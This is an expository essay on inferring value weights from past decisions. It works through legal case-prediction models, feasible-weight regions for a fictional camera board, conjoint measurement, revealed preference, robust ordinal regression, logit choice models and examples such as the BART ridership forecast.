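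In the model, holding the manufacturer responsible serves the public good but may be unfair to a blameless company. A judge finds the factor "the manufacturer was responsible" if the weighted gain in public good at least equals the weighted loss of fairness. To illustrate this, Zurek and colleagues chose weights of 3 for public good and 5 for fairness for Gibson, and 8 and 4 for Traynor.

| Situation | Gain in public good | Loss of fairness | Gibson's total | Traynor's total |
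|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court can infer negligence | 2 | 1 | 6 − 5 = 1 | 16 − 4 = 12 |
| Manufacturer was not negligent | 4 | 3 | 12 − 15 = −3 | 32 − 12 = 20 |

Both judges find the factor in the first situation, but only Traynor finds it in the second. If a clerk recorded Gibson's second case as a list of factors, the list would omit the manufacturer's responsibility. Someone inferring Gibson's weights from that list would miss that he had weighed fairness against the public good and preferred fairness.

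The same problem affects the reason model, which starts from an agreed list of factors. Judges probably often weigh values differently. Zurek and colleagues cite figures showing that the US Supreme Court was unanimous in only 36% of its decisions between 2000 and 2018. A ranking inferred from a divided court's rulings may not match the ranking held by any of its judges.

### Comparing bundles of values

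Most disputes have several values on each side, so the method also needs a way to compare sets of values. If the top value is far more important than the rest, we can remove any values the two sides share and compare the strongest one left on each side. If the values are nearly equal, it makes more sense to count them and use the ranking to break ties. Adding up weights works for cases in between, but requires a numerical weight for each value.

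Chorley and Bench-Capon used five values for trade secret law. In one of their theories, they ranked and weighted them as follows:

- encouraging confidentiality agreements: 1.5
- allowing competition by legitimate means: 0.7
- expecting owners to make reasonable efforts to protect their secrets: 0.3
- discouraging questionable means of getting a secret: 0.1
- protecting information of material worth: 0.1

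We can apply these weights to *CMI*, one of their cases. Two factors favoured the plaintiff. The defendant had agreed not to disclose the information (confidentiality agreements), and the plaintiff had taken security measures (reasonable efforts). Five factors favoured the defendant. Competitors knew the information, the defendant had generated it independently, and others could work it out from the product (legitimate means for all three). The plaintiff had also disclosed it to outsiders and in a public forum (reasonable efforts for both).

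| Method | Plaintiff | Defendant | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest unshared value | 1.5 | 0.7 | plaintiff |
| Number of values | 2 | 2 | tie |
| Sum, counting each value once | 1.8 | 1.0 | plaintiff |
| Sum, counting each factor | 1.8 | 2.7 | defendant |

The defendant won the real case, and only the last method predicts this, because it counts each of the three signs of legitimate competition separately. That could be a reasonable way to measure how strongly the facts support a value, or it could be double counting, since others can often work out information that competitors already know.

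The first and third methods agree because Chorley and Bench-Capon set each weight at twice the one below it plus 0.1. Each value therefore outweighs all the lower ones combined, so if we count each value once, the weights can only reproduce the ranking. They report that counting by value and counting by factor misclassified the same cases, although on their stated weights *CMI* should be an exception.

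### Tests on trade secret cases

Chorley and Bench-Capon tested the approach on 32 cases. They built and adjusted their theories on 14, split evenly between plaintiffs and defendants, and kept 18 for testing. They built three theories:

- The "safe" theory took four precedents and ranked all of the winner's factors together above all of the loser's.
- The "simple" theory used as few factors as possible to cover the 14 cases.
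- The "value-driven" theory began with a ranking that the authors found plausible, and they then looked for four precedents to support it.

They applied each theory with four comparison methods that used rankings without weights. They also tried adding all the factors the theory had left out, placing each one according to its value. This directly tests the central claim that factors get their importance from values. If they do, a ranking learned from some factors should work for others.

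| Theory | Errors in 18 test cases, original factors | Errors in 18 test cases, all factors |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 3 to 8 | 4 to 6 |
| Simple | 4 to 5 | 6 to 7 |
| Value-driven | 5 to 6 | 3 to 4 |

Chorley and Bench-Capon take their results as support for the claim, partly because the extra factors improved two of the theories' fit to the original 14 cases. On the test cases, however, the extra factors reduced errors in all four comparisons for the value-driven theory but increased them in seven of the eight comparisons for the other two. The value-driven theory was also the only one whose ranking came from the authors' own reflection rather than from the record.

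The plaintiff won 14 of the 18 test cases, so always guessing "plaintiff" would have produced only four errors. Most of the unweighted theories did no better.

Adding up weights worked better. With all factors included, the safe theory made one error in 32 cases, and the value-driven theory made two. The 32 cases include those used to build the theories, but the safe theory made at most one error in the 18 test cases, which beats guessing. The sample is small, though, with only four wins for defendants. A later version also moved factors up and down a scale of strength to find the best position, which makes a good fit less impressive.

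The most persistent error was in *Mineral Deposits*, which the plaintiff won. The court seems to have stressed that the plaintiff had lent out the product in confidence, but none of the factors used to describe the case covered this, so adjusting the value weights could not supply the missing fact.

*Modeling Purposive Legal Argumentation and Case Outcome Prediction Using Argument Schemes* (Grabmair, 2016) describes VJAP, a system that learns the weights from past trade secret cases instead of having them set by hand. VJAP gives a weight to each effect of a fact on a value, and repeatedly adjusts these weights to fit the cases. For each case, it builds a network of arguments, which includes analogies to precedents that involved similar trade-offs, as well as objections based on how those precedents differ. It then combines the weights across the network into a confidence level for the outcome,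 and writes out the arguments as text.

Grabmair compared VJAP with standard machine-learning algorithms, which predict outcomes without giving legal arguments, and with IBP, an earlier program that predicts cases issue by issue. He considers VJAP's predictions promising compared with those of the machine-learning algorithms, but says there were too few cases for a statistically rigorous assessment. The result is therefore better evidence that a program can combine learned weights with legal argument than that the weights it learned are correct.

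VJAP also learns a separate weight for each kind of effect on a value such as confidentiality, rather than one weight for the value as a whole. It therefore doesn't have to assume that every factor serves its value equally, but its weights are harder to apply to a new kind of fact, whose effect has no learned weight.

Lawyers may object to learned weights even if the weights predict well. Bench-Capon and colleagues point out that people can debate whether a factor is present or which value it serves by reading the judgements, whereas a learned number can be justified only by the process that produced it and its performance on test data. VJAP's written arguments partly answer this objection because a lawyer can check the precedents they cite, but the strength of each argument still depends on the fitted numbers.

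### Balancing values by optimisation

*Tipping the Scales* (Araszkiewicz, Zurek and colleagues, 2025) offers an alternative without fixed weights on values. It follows the legal theorist Robert Alexy in treating legal principles as commands to realise each value as far as possible. It also sets a minimum level for each value and rules out any option that falls below a minimum.

Their example is based on an anti-smog rule for Kraków. In 2016 the regional parliament banned coal and wood heating in the city, and owners of coal heating systems complained that the ban violated their property rights and their right to equal protection. The courts upheld it. Araszkiewicz and colleagues compare a ban with a rule requiring filters and a rule with no limits, using scores that they set by hand:

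| Value | Minimum | No limits | Filters | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private property | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Equal rights | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Health | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Environment | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The option with no limits falls below the minimums for health and the environment. For the other two, the model takes each value's surplus over its minimum, adds 0.01 (since zero has no logarithm), takes the base-10 logarithm, and averages the results across the four values. The average is about −0.73 for the ban and −1.08 for filters, so the ban ranks first.

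The logarithm gives priority to values that are close to their minimum. Raising a surplus from 0 to 0.1 adds more than eight times as much to the total as raising it from 0.3 to 0.4. The trade-off rate between health and property therefore depends on how well the city already protects each. This could suit the camera board, whose members may care more about the last bit of privacy in a street than about the first bit they give up.

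However, the result depends heavily on the minimum levels. If the minimum for private property were 0.75 instead of 0.6, the ban would be ruled out and filters would be the best option. Araszkiewicz and colleagues accept that other numbers could explain the same decision, but say the numbers are not entirely arbitrary, because they must stay within certain ranges to fit the outcome. In this example, a court using their model and scores would have upheld the ban with a minimum for private property of 0.6 or 0.3, but not with one above 0.7. So we can't tell from the ruling whether the court had 0.6 or 0.3 in mind.

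## Calculating which weights fit a consistent record

Araszkiewicz and colleagues chose numbers that fit one ruling. We can also calculate every set of weights that fits a whole series of rulings. Suppose the camera board's clerk scores four past schemes for safety gain, privacy loss and cost, each on a scale from 0 to 10. Doubling all the weights would double every total without changing which schemes pass, so only the ratios between weights matter. We can therefore set the weight of a point of safety at 1, and call the weight of a point of privacy *a* and the weight of a point of cost *b*:

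total = safety gain − (a × privacy loss) − (b × cost)

The board approves a scheme if its total is above zero, so each decision gives us an inequality.

| Scheme | Safety gain | Privacy loss | Cost | Decision | Inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 | 2 | approved | 6 − 4a − 2b > 0 |
| B | 4 | 6 | 1 | rejected | 4 − 6a − b < 0 |
| C | 5 | 1 | 6 | approved | 5 − a − 6b > 0 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 5 | rejected | 2 − a − 5b < 0 |

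On a graph of a against b, each inequality rules out everything on one side of a straight line. The *feasible weights*, those that satisfy all four inequalities, fill a region with four corners. At each corner, two of the board's decisions would have been ties.

The weight of privacy runs from about 0.54 to 1.44 across this region, so we can't tell whether a point of privacy counts for more or less than a point of safety. The weight of cost runs from 0.11 to 0.74, so a point of safety outweighs a point of cost, but cost still has some weight. If it had none, a would have to be above 2 for D to be rejected and below 1.5 for A to be approved.

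### A certain decision from uncertain weights

The board now considers two new schemes. E has a safety gain of 8, a privacy loss of 5 and a cost of 1. F has a safety gain of 7, a privacy loss of 7 and a cost of 1. Each scheme's total is a sum of fixed multiples of a and b, so its highest and lowest values are at the corners of the region.

| Corner (tied schemes) | a | b | Total for E | Total for F |
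|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and D | 1.44 | 0.11 | 0.67 | −3.22 |
| A and C | 1.18 | 0.64 | 1.45 | −1.91 |
| B and C | 0.54 | 0.74 | 4.54 | 2.46 |
| B and D | 0.62 | 0.28 | 4.62 | 2.38 |

The board should approve E under every feasible weighting. We can't show this with an a fortiori argument from the old cases, because E reduces privacy more than either approved scheme does, but the additive rule lets us show it by scaling A up. A scheme one and a quarter times the size of A would score 7.5, 5 and 2.5, and its total would be one and a quarter times A's, so also above zero. E has a larger safety gain than that scheme, the same privacy loss and a lower cost, so its total is above zero too.

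The board could approve or reject F, and we would learn a lot about the weights from its decision. If the board approved F, a would have to lie between 0.54 and 0.97, so a point of safety would count for more than a point of privacy. If it rejected F, a would have to lie between 0.90 and 1.44.

The clerk can therefore advise on E without knowing the weights, and should check the range of a scheme's total before trying to narrow the range of each weight. If E were the only scheme on the agenda, asking the members whether privacy matters more than safety would be a waste of time.

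### Weights and their scales

Since weights depend on units, these figures for a and b hold only for the clerk's scales. If we use swing weights instead, changing the list of schemes can change which value has the larger weight. Suppose a is 0.9, so a point of privacy counts for slightly less than a point of safety. In the four old schemes, privacy loss varies by five points (from 1 to 6) and safety gain by four (from 2 to 6). The full range of privacy is then worth 4.5 and that of safety 4, so privacy has the larger swing weight. Adding E widens the safety range to six points, which gives safety the larger swing weight.

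For this reason Bouyssou and Pirlot, in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, call these numbers "scaling constants" and, like the UK guidance, object to deriving them from importance alone. People seem to judge importance without thinking about ranges. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* reports two experiments on whether people give a value more weight, as they should, when the options differ more widely on it. When the experimenters asked directly for importance weights, the range made no difference. So if the board writes in its reasons that "privacy matters more to us than safety", the clerk shouldn't turn that into the inequality a > 1.

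### When an additive rule exists

A set of judgements can be free of obvious contradictions and still fit no additive rule. An additive rule first requires *independence*, meaning that if two options are equally good on some value, the level they share doesn't affect which of them is better. Bouyssou and Pirlot give the counterexample of a diner who prefers red wine with beef and white wine with fish. The board would also violate independence if it preferred a safer, more intrusive scheme to a gentler one when both were cheap, but reversed its preference when both were expensive.

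Independence isn't enough. Bouyssou and Pirlot give an example that we can restate for cameras, with three levels of safety and three levels of privacy protection. Suppose the board makes three judgements:

| Better scheme | Worse scheme |
|---|---|
| high safety, poor privacy | low safety, good privacy |
| low safety, fair privacy | medium safety, poor privacy |
| medium safety, good privacy | high safety, fair privacy |

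A complete ranking of the nine combinations can include all these judgements and still satisfy independence, but no additive rule can fit them. Each level of safety and each level of privacy appears exactly once in each column, so an additive rule gives both columns the same total, whatever number we give each level. But to fit the judgements, every scheme on the left must score higher than the one on its right, which would give the left column a higher total.

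*Cancellation conditions* rule out patterns like this. An additive rule exists for a finite set of options if and only if the ranking is complete and satisfies the cancellation conditions for collections of judgements of every size. No fixed number of these conditions is enough for all finite sets, but a computer can test any particular ranking by checking whether the inequalities have a solution. The board's four decisions pass this test because the feasible region isn't empty. This is only weak evidence that the board uses an additive rule, since four decisions give such a rule few chances to fail. Whether values really keep a constant weight is a separate question.

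### Measuring values by matching them

If we can ask new questions, we can often determine the weights much more precisely than a region of possible values. Physicists can measure length by laying copies of a standard rod end to end, but losses of privacy can't be combined this way. In 1964 the psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey showed that measurement doesn't require this kind of physical addition. *Fundamental Measurement* quotes their description of *conjoint measurement*, which uses people's comparisons of pairs, each made up of two different quantities.

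Bouyssou and Pirlot explain the procedure using the example of a consultant choosing an office. He says that a rise from 70 to 78 per cent in the share of his clients living nearby would exactly offset a commute five minutes longer. Starting from 78 per cent, he says that the share would have to rise to 88 per cent to offset the same five minutes. The steps from 70 to 78 and from 78 to 88 must therefore be worth the same to him. By repeating the question, an analyst can mark out steps of equal value along the whole scale, then use them to measure the value of changes in the commute.

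With three or more relevant values, this method produces an additive rule if the consultant's ranking is complete, transitive and independent, if exact matches are available where the method needs them, and if enough smaller steps always add up to any larger one. With only two values, his exact matches must also satisfy a cancellation condition. The rule is unique except for the choice of unit and of a zero point on each scale, so his ranking determines the trade-offs.

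The camera board's record contains no exact matches, and nobody chose the old schemes to be informative. *Identifying two piecewise linear additive value functions from anonymous preference information* (2026) proves that a finite number of carefully chosen questions about exact matches is enough to recover two additive rules at once. This works even if the answers are anonymised, provided that the curves in both rules consist of straight segments with joints fixed in advance. The clerk could put such questions to living members, but not to a board that has left office.

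It is less of an obstacle that the board only said yes or no. *Additive conjoint measurement with ordered categories* (Bouyssou and Marchant, 2010) shows that sorting options into ordered classes can also produce an additive rule that is close to unique. But this result requires sorting the whole set of options, and the board has sorted only four.

### What consistent choices guarantee

Economists have a test of consistency that doesn't assume that values add up. It uses records of what someone bought at which prices. Suppose the town buys police patrols and street lights:

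- In the first year a patrol costs £2,000 and a light £1,000. The town buys four patrols and one light for £9,000, although one patrol and four lights would have cost £6,000.
- In the second year the prices are the other way round. The town buys one patrol and four lights for £9,000, although four patrols and one light would have cost £6,000.

In each year the town could have bought the other year's bundle and had money left over. If it always prefers more to less, no stable ranking of the bundles can explain both choices. The *generalised axiom of revealed preference* extends this test to longer chains of choices. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2019) states it as follows: if the buyer could have afforded the second bundle when buying the first, the third when buying the second, and so on, then the first bundle must have cost at least as much as the last when the buyer chose the last.

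In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that any finite set of purchases that passes this test could have come from someone maximising a *utility function*, which is a numerical score for bundles. The theorem also guarantees that one such function rises with the amount of every good and is concave, which roughly means that further units never add more to the score than earlier ones. The purchases don't show that the buyer's own preferences have these properties. As *New developments in revealed preference theory* (2019) points out, the hypothesis that a consumer maximises a concave utility makes the same testable predictions as a much looser hypothesis, so no finite set of purchases could support one over the other.

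Afriat's theorem doesn't guarantee that the score is unique. *Dynamics of Information Diffusion and Social Sensing* (2014) explains that any transformation that keeps the bundles in the same order fits the purchases equally well. Often the purchases don't determine the order either. According to *Revealed Price Preference* (2018), if the purchases don't show, directly or through a chain of comparisons, that one bundle is at least as good as another, some preference that fits the data ranks the second bundle above the first. The theorem also doesn't guarantee an additive rule or a constant trade-off rate, so even a long record of consistent purchases might not reveal how many street lights a town would accept in place of a patrol.

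The camera board's record has no prices or budgets of this kind, so the clerk can't apply the test to it directly. But the same caution applies to anyone who concludes from a public body's consistency that a single set of weights must be behind its decisions.

### Curves instead of fixed weights

Decision analysts have long used inequalities like the board's to help people rank options. UTA (from the French for "additive utility") is one of the oldest of these methods, dating from 1982. It drops the assumption that every point on a scale counts equally:

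1. The decision-maker ranks some options they know well.
2. The analyst gives each value a curve made of straight segments. The unknowns are the heights of the curve at the joints.
3. Each comparison in the ranking becomes an inequality between sums of these heights.
4. A computer finds the curves that reproduce the ranking with the smallest total error.

If the smallest error is zero, at least one set of curves fits the judgements. If it is larger, the curves may need more segments, or the judgements may contradict one another and require different methods.

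When one set of curves fits the past judgements perfectly, infinitely many others usually do too. Bouyssou and Pirlot warn that the set the computer returns has no special status, because it depends on an arbitrary choice about how to add up errors. Minimising the largest error instead of the total might well have produced different curves and a different ranking of new options.

Greco, Mousseau and Slowinski (2005), in *Ordinal regression revisited*, therefore keep all the curves that fit. They also drop the straight segments and allow any curve along which a better score never counts for less. For each pair of options, a computer finds the smallest and largest possible difference between their totals. Later work on this approach, called *robust ordinal regression*, uses two terms for the results, which *Deck of Cards method for Hierarchical, Robust and Stochastic Ordinal Regression* (2024)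 defines:

- One option is *necessarily* preferred to another if it is at least as good under every rule that fits.
- It is *possibly* preferred if it is at least as good under at least one rule that fits.

We did the same for E and F when we compared them with a total of zero. With straight-line weights, approval of E is necessary, while approval and rejection of F are both possible.

Greco and colleagues illustrate their method with a company director hiring a sales manager. A recruitment agency has scored the candidates from 0 to 100 on sales management experience, international experience and human qualities. Before the director expresses any preference, the only necessary conclusions come from the same a fortiori inference as before, that a candidate who scores at least as high as another on every criterion is at least as good overall.

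The director has attended four of the interviews, and he judges Ferret and Frechet equally good, Fourny less good and Fleichman worse still. We can now compare Ferret with Martin, whom the director hasn't met.

| Candidate | Sales experience | International experience | Human qualities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferret | 35 | 62 | 25 |
| Frechet | 9 | 62 | 88 |
| Martin | 0 | 24 | 73 |

Martin has a far better score than Ferret for human qualities, so we can't tell from the scores alone which of them is better. But Frechet scores higher than Martin on all three criteria, and the director thinks Ferret is as good as Frechet. Ferret is therefore necessarily at least as good as Martin.

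This inference is safe because it assumes so little, but allowing any curve also removes conclusions that depend on straight lines. Suppose the board regards any privacy loss above four points as intolerable. It could still approve A and C, reject B because of its privacy loss, and reject D because of its cost. It would then reject E. The record contains no approved scheme with a privacy loss above four, so it doesn't limit how much the fifth point might matter. To be consistent, the board must approve E if each point of privacy counts equally, but it could approve or reject E if the curve can take any shape. The clerk would have to justify assuming a straight line before telling the board that its past decisions commit it to approving E.

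More information about the old decisions can narrow the range without assuming a shape. Greco and colleagues let decision-makers say that they prefer one option to a second by more than they prefer a third to a fourth. If the minutes show that A passed unanimously and C by a single vote, the clerk might infer that A had the higher total. With straight-line weights, that inference would lower the upper limit on a from 1.44 to 1.18, although F would remain open. It would also assume that a larger majority means the members thought a scheme was better, but members sometimes vote together for other reasons.

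### Choosing one set of weights

Some users need a single answer for every case, so analysts have proposed many rules for choosing one point in the feasible region. Wójcik, Kadziński and Ciomek (2022), in *Selection of a representative sorting model in a preference disaggregation setting*, review and compare procedures that look for, among others, the most discriminating, the most central or the most parsimonious model. We can try three choices on the board's record:

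| Choice | a | b | Total for F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearest decisions: make the smallest margin among the four old decisions as large as possible | 0.95 | 0.46 | −0.12 |
| Centre of the region, with the weight of safety fixed at 1 | 0.95 | 0.43 | −0.11 |
| Centre of the region, with the weight of privacy fixed at 1, then converted back | 0.77 | 0.49 | 1.14 |

The first choice assumes that the board's decisions were as clear-cut as the record allows, which seems wrong for a board that argued for hours over scheme C. The centre assumes that every point in the region is equally plausible. That assumption isn't neutral, because the last two rows use the same four decisions and the same idea of a centre, but the board rejects F in one and approves it in the other.

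The share of the region that supports approving F depends on the scale, because weights spread evenly when we fix the weight of safety are not spread evenly when we fix the weight of privacy. Measured by area, the share is 48 per cent when we fix safety and 76 per cent when we fix privacy, so neither figure gives the probability that the board would approve F. The range of totals for a necessary conclusion also changes with the scale, but the sign of the totals doesn't, so the board approves E in both cases.

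A parsimonious choice uses as few values as possible. *Preference Disaggregation Analysis with Criteria Selection in a Regularization Framework* (2025) adds this kind of selection to UTA. It makes sense if someone has listed many possible values and suspects that many of them never affected a decision. It would be riskier for a value that rarely came up, since a small effect in the record may only mean that the old schemes hardly differed on it. None of the board's three values can be removed, because every rule that reproduces all four decisions uses safety, privacy and cost.

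An analyst can also present several sets of weights. *Supporting the robust ordinal regression approach to multiple criteria decision aiding* (2021) shows how to find the smallest number of rules that together reproduce every necessary preference and every pair that the judgements leave open. The clerk would need only two for F. If a point of privacy is worth 0.7 points of safety and a point of cost is worth 0.5, F totals 1.6 and passes. If they are worth 1.2 and 0.4, F totals −1.8 and fails. Both sets of weights reproduce all four old decisions, so the members would have to make a new judgement about privacy to choose between them.

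## Estimating weights from inconsistent choices, and forecasting with them

The clerk then finds a fifth decision in the files. The board rejected Scheme G, which had a safety gain of 6, a privacy loss of 3 and a cost of 2. It approved Scheme A, which had the same safety gain and cost but a greater privacy loss of 4.

No weights fit all five decisions, so the region of feasible weights is now empty. The board could approve A and reject G only if a loss of privacy counted in a scheme's favour, and with any such weights it would also have rejected C.

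The two decisions could conflict for many reasons. Two members may have been away when the board considered G, or G may have looked out over a school, which the three scores don't capture. The clerk may have scored one of the schemes wrongly. She has no good reason to throw out one decision rather than the other, so it makes more sense to keep both and estimate how reliably the board follows its own weights.

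### Choices with a random part

Economists estimate weights from inconsistent choices with the *random-utility model*, which assumes that a decision-maker scores each option by its weighted total plus a random amount and picks the option with the highest score. The random amount stands for everything the analyst can't see, such as facts missing from the file or tastes that differ between people. McFadden (2002), in *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models*, recalls arriving at this model in the mid-1960s. He noticed that when tastes vary, people facing the same prices choose different options, so the share choosing each option should change predictably with its cost and other attributes.

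If the random amounts follow one convenient distribution, the result is the *logit* formula. For a yes-or-no decision like the board's, it is:

probability of approval = 1 / (1 + e^(−μ × total))

Here e is about 2.718, and μ (the Greek letter mu) measures how consistent the decision-maker is. A scheme with a total of zero has a 50 per cent chance whatever μ is. A scheme with a total of 1 has a 62 per cent chance if μ is 0.5 and an 88 per cent chance if μ is 2. Bierlaire's *Derivation of the logit model* shows that every option becomes equally likely as μ approaches zero, and that the best option is always chosen as μ grows without limit. The second extreme is the error-free rule that the clerk used for the first four schemes.

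A computer fits the model by searching for the weights and μ that make the actual decisions most probable. With the weight of safety fixed at 1, the board's five decisions give a privacy weight of about 1.39, a cost weight of about 0.38 and a μ of about 0.7.

| Scheme | Decision | Estimated chance of approval |
|---|---|---|
| A | approved | 44% |
| B | rejected | 3% |
| C | approved | 72% |
| D | rejected | 29% |
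| G | rejected | 68% |
| E | new | 61% |
| F | new | 10% |

Under the model, the approval of A and the rejection of G were both slightly unlikely, so neither decision alone accounts for the contradiction. Under the straight-line rule, the first four decisions implied that the board must approve E, but the model gives E only a 61 per cent chance of approval. F, which those decisions left unsettled, now looks likely to be rejected. The clerk shouldn't rely on either forecast, because she has estimated three numbers from only five decisions.

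The model also assumes that errors in either direction are equally likely. If the board always underestimates running costs, the estimated weight on cost will be too low.

### Why raw coefficients can't be compared

The computer estimates one *coefficient* for each value: 0.71 for safety, 0.98 for privacy and 0.27 for cost. Each coefficient is μ multiplied by that value's weight. If we doubled all the weights and halved μ, every probability would stay the same. Bierlaire explains that the data therefore identify only the products, and that analysts usually set μ to 1 and estimate the coefficients. We fixed the weight of safety at 1 instead, which also sets the scale.

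This causes trouble when people compare two groups. Suppose two towns have exactly the same weights, but one board reads every file carefully and the other rushes through a long agenda:

| | Careful board (μ = 2) | Hurried board (μ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety coefficient | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Privacy coefficient | −1.8 | −0.45 |
| Cost coefficient | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| Privacy ÷ safety, ignoring signs | 0.9 | 0.9 |

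The careful board's privacy coefficient is four times as large only because the board makes fewer random errors, so comparing the coefficients directly would wrongly suggest that it cares four times as much about privacy. Swait and Louviere (1993), in *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison of Multinomial Logit Models*, pointed out that market researchers generally didn't recognise this problem, and proposed allowing for a difference in scale before testing whether the weights differ.

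Ratios avoid the problem, because μ cancels out. Suppose a study of commuters finds a coefficient of −0.04 for each minute of travel and −0.20 for each dollar of cost. A minute is then worth 0.04 ÷ 0.20 = 0.20 dollars, or $12 an hour. If a second group has coefficients of −0.08 and −0.40, its members choose more consistently but also value an hour at $12. If its coefficients are instead −0.08 and −0.20, they value an hour at $24.

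Uncertainty in a coefficient carries over to any ratio calculated from it. If the cost coefficient in the first study could be anywhere between −0.10 and −0.30, an hour could be worth anything from $8 to $24.

Differences in weights are harder to tell from differences in consistency when people may differ in both. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* describes a dispute over a popular model that gives each consumer their own weights. Some researchers argue that much of the apparent variation in weights comes from all of a person's coefficients going up or down together, which would mean only that some people choose more randomly than others. The paper develops a model that allows for both kinds of variation and compares it with the alternatives on ten data sets. Davis, Burton and Kragt cite a warning that even such a model may not be able to separate the two.

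A forecast has to account for consistency, though. The careful board and the hurried board would agree on which schemes deserve approval, but a scheme with a total of 1 has an 88 per cent chance of getting it from the careful board and a 62 per cent chance from the hurried one. If the clerk used the careful board's coefficients to predict the hurried board's votes, she would be far too confident.

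### When the judges disagree

The model so far treats the board as one decision-maker with one set of weights. Suppose a court assigns each case to a single judge, and that half its judges give privacy a weight of 0.5 and half give it 1.5. All of them give safety a weight of 1, and cost is not a factor. An analyst who pools their decisions will probably estimate a privacy weight near 1, which none of the judges uses.

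| Case | Total at 0.5 | Total at 1.5 | Total at the pooled weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety gain 5, privacy loss 5 | +2.5 | −2.5 | 0 |
| Safety gain 10, privacy loss 8 | +6 | −2 | +2 |

In the first case, the pooled model gives a 50 per cent chance of approval. That is the right forecast if we don't know which judge will hear the case, but a reader could wrongly conclude from it that the judges find the case difficult, when they all find it easy. The pooled model will also have a low μ, because it treats disagreement between judges as randomness in each judge's choices. In the second case, it gives approval a better than even chance, although half the judges would always refuse.

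A court that votes as a panel creates a different problem, because its outcomes can hide disagreement among its judges. If five judges have a weight of 0.5 and four have a weight of 1.5, the majority always prevails, so the court's outcomes look like those of one perfectly consistent judge with a weight of 0.5. If one of the five retires and her successor has a weight of 1.5, the court's weight triples. The individual votes would have shown that one replacement could do this, but the record of outcomes would not.

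Judges do seem to differ in this way. Cahill-O’Callaghan and Richards (2019), in *Policy, Principle, or Values*, analysed the language of judgements in three divided medical cases. In the Australian case *Chappel v Hart*, about a surgeon who hadn't warned a patient of a risk, Justice Kirby stressed the patient's right to decide about her own treatment. Justice Hayne stressed the limits of negligence law, which Cahill-O’Callaghan and Richards class as a concern for the stability of society. They also found that majority and dissenting judges appealed to "public policy" without defining it, and reached opposite conclusions. An analyst who coded each judgement by whether it mentioned policy would miss this disagreement.

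The obvious remedy is to estimate weights for each judge separately, but this requires many recorded votes per judge. With fewer votes, an analyst can estimate how the weights are distributed across the whole court. Analysts usually assume a bell curve, which would fit poorly here because it would put most judges' weights near 1, and no judge has a weight near 1.

### Forecasting trips on a railway that hadn't opened

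The best-known test of the random-utility model came from the Bay Area Rapid Transit railway (BART) in San Francisco. In 1971, planners forecast travel with "gravity models", in which traffic between two zones of a city rises with their size and falls with the travel time between them. McFadden thought these models too coarse to show how a new railway would change people's choices, so he proposed modelling individual travellers.

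His team surveyed commuters in 1972 and ran a larger survey in 1973. They used people's existing choices between driving, sharing a car and taking the bus to estimate how people weighed factors such as travel time, cost and waiting. Nobody in those data had commuted by BART, but the team could describe a BART trip by the same attributes, apply the weights and predict how many people would take it. They interviewed the same people again in 1975, when the trains were running.

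| Way of getting to work | Forecast share | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 55.8% | 59.9% |
| Sharing a car | 22.9% | 21.7% |
| Bus | 14.9% | 12.2% |
| BART | 6.3% | 6.2% |

The official forecast for BART was about 15 per cent. McFadden says it rested loosely on gravity-model calculations, with some boosterism added.

This is good evidence for the method, because the team made its forecast before it could know the answer, and an established method was badly wrong. But McFadden admits that they were partly "right for the wrong reasons". They overestimated how far people would walk to public transport, and so underestimated how much it mattered whether travellers could reach a station by car or bus. The BART forecast was out by only a tenth of a percentage point, but the forecast for driving alone was out by four points, and the forecast for how many people would keep using buses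 was more than a fifth too high. If the researchers had used the weight for walking to decide where to put the next station, they could have made an expensive mistake.

The logit formula itself may have contributed to the error about buses. With several options, it becomes:

probability of choosing an option = e^(μ × its total) ÷ the sum of e^(μ × total) over all the options

The ratio between two options' probabilities therefore depends only on their own totals, whatever else is available. McFadden's *Quantal Choice Analysis* (1976) surveys models of this kind. Suppose a commuter is equally likely to drive or take the bus, and a new railway gets a 20 per cent chance. The formula then gives driving and the bus 40 per cent each. But a railway is much more like a bus than a car, so most of its passengers will probably come from the buses, and the formula will predict too many bus passengers.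 The camera board would have the same problem if it had to choose one of several schemes and one company submitted a near copy of another's proposal.

### Using one place's values in another

Governments often need to value something in a place where nobody has studied it, such as a day's fishing at a particular lake. Rather than pay for a new survey, an agency may use results from a study of another lake. Economists call this *benefit transfer*. In a *value transfer*, the agency copies the value estimated for the other lake. In a *function transfer*, it copies a formula that relates the value to factors such as visitors' income and water quality, then enters the new lake's details.

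When both places have been studied, researchers can test this by comparing the transferred figure with the result of the new site's own study. Kaul, Boyle and colleagues, in *What can we learn from benefit transfer errors?*, collected 1,071 such comparisons from 31 studies. The median error was 39 per cent, and function transfers were more accurate than value transfers. So if a local study valued a day's fishing at $50, about half of transferred figures would be off by more than $19.50.

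Some of that error probably comes from the local studies, which are themselves only estimates. Whether an error of this size matters depends on how close the estimated benefit is to the cost. If the transferred benefit is $10 million, an agency can be fairly comfortable about a clean-up that costs $3 million, but not about one that costs $9 million.

Perhaps function transfers perform better because people in different places have broadly similar weights but face different circumstances. The camera board could copy a neighbouring town's finding that a set of cameras at a bus station was worth £40,000, or it could copy that town's weights and apply them to its own station's crime figures and its own windows. Copying the weights seems more sensible, though it would still go wrong if residents of the two towns care about privacy to different degrees.

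### Predicting what a court will do

Political scientists began assigning numbers to the facts of court cases before McFadden studied freeways. *Predicting Supreme Court Decisions Mathematically* (Kort, 1957) examined US Supreme Court cases about whether a state should have given a poor defendant a lawyer. At the time, in most non-capital cases, a state had to provide a lawyer only if special circumstances, such as the defendant's youth or lack of education, would have made a trial without one unfair. Kort took some of the decided cases, identified the facts that had influenced them, and used a formula to give each fact a number. He reported that he could use these numbers to correctly predict the rest of the cases.

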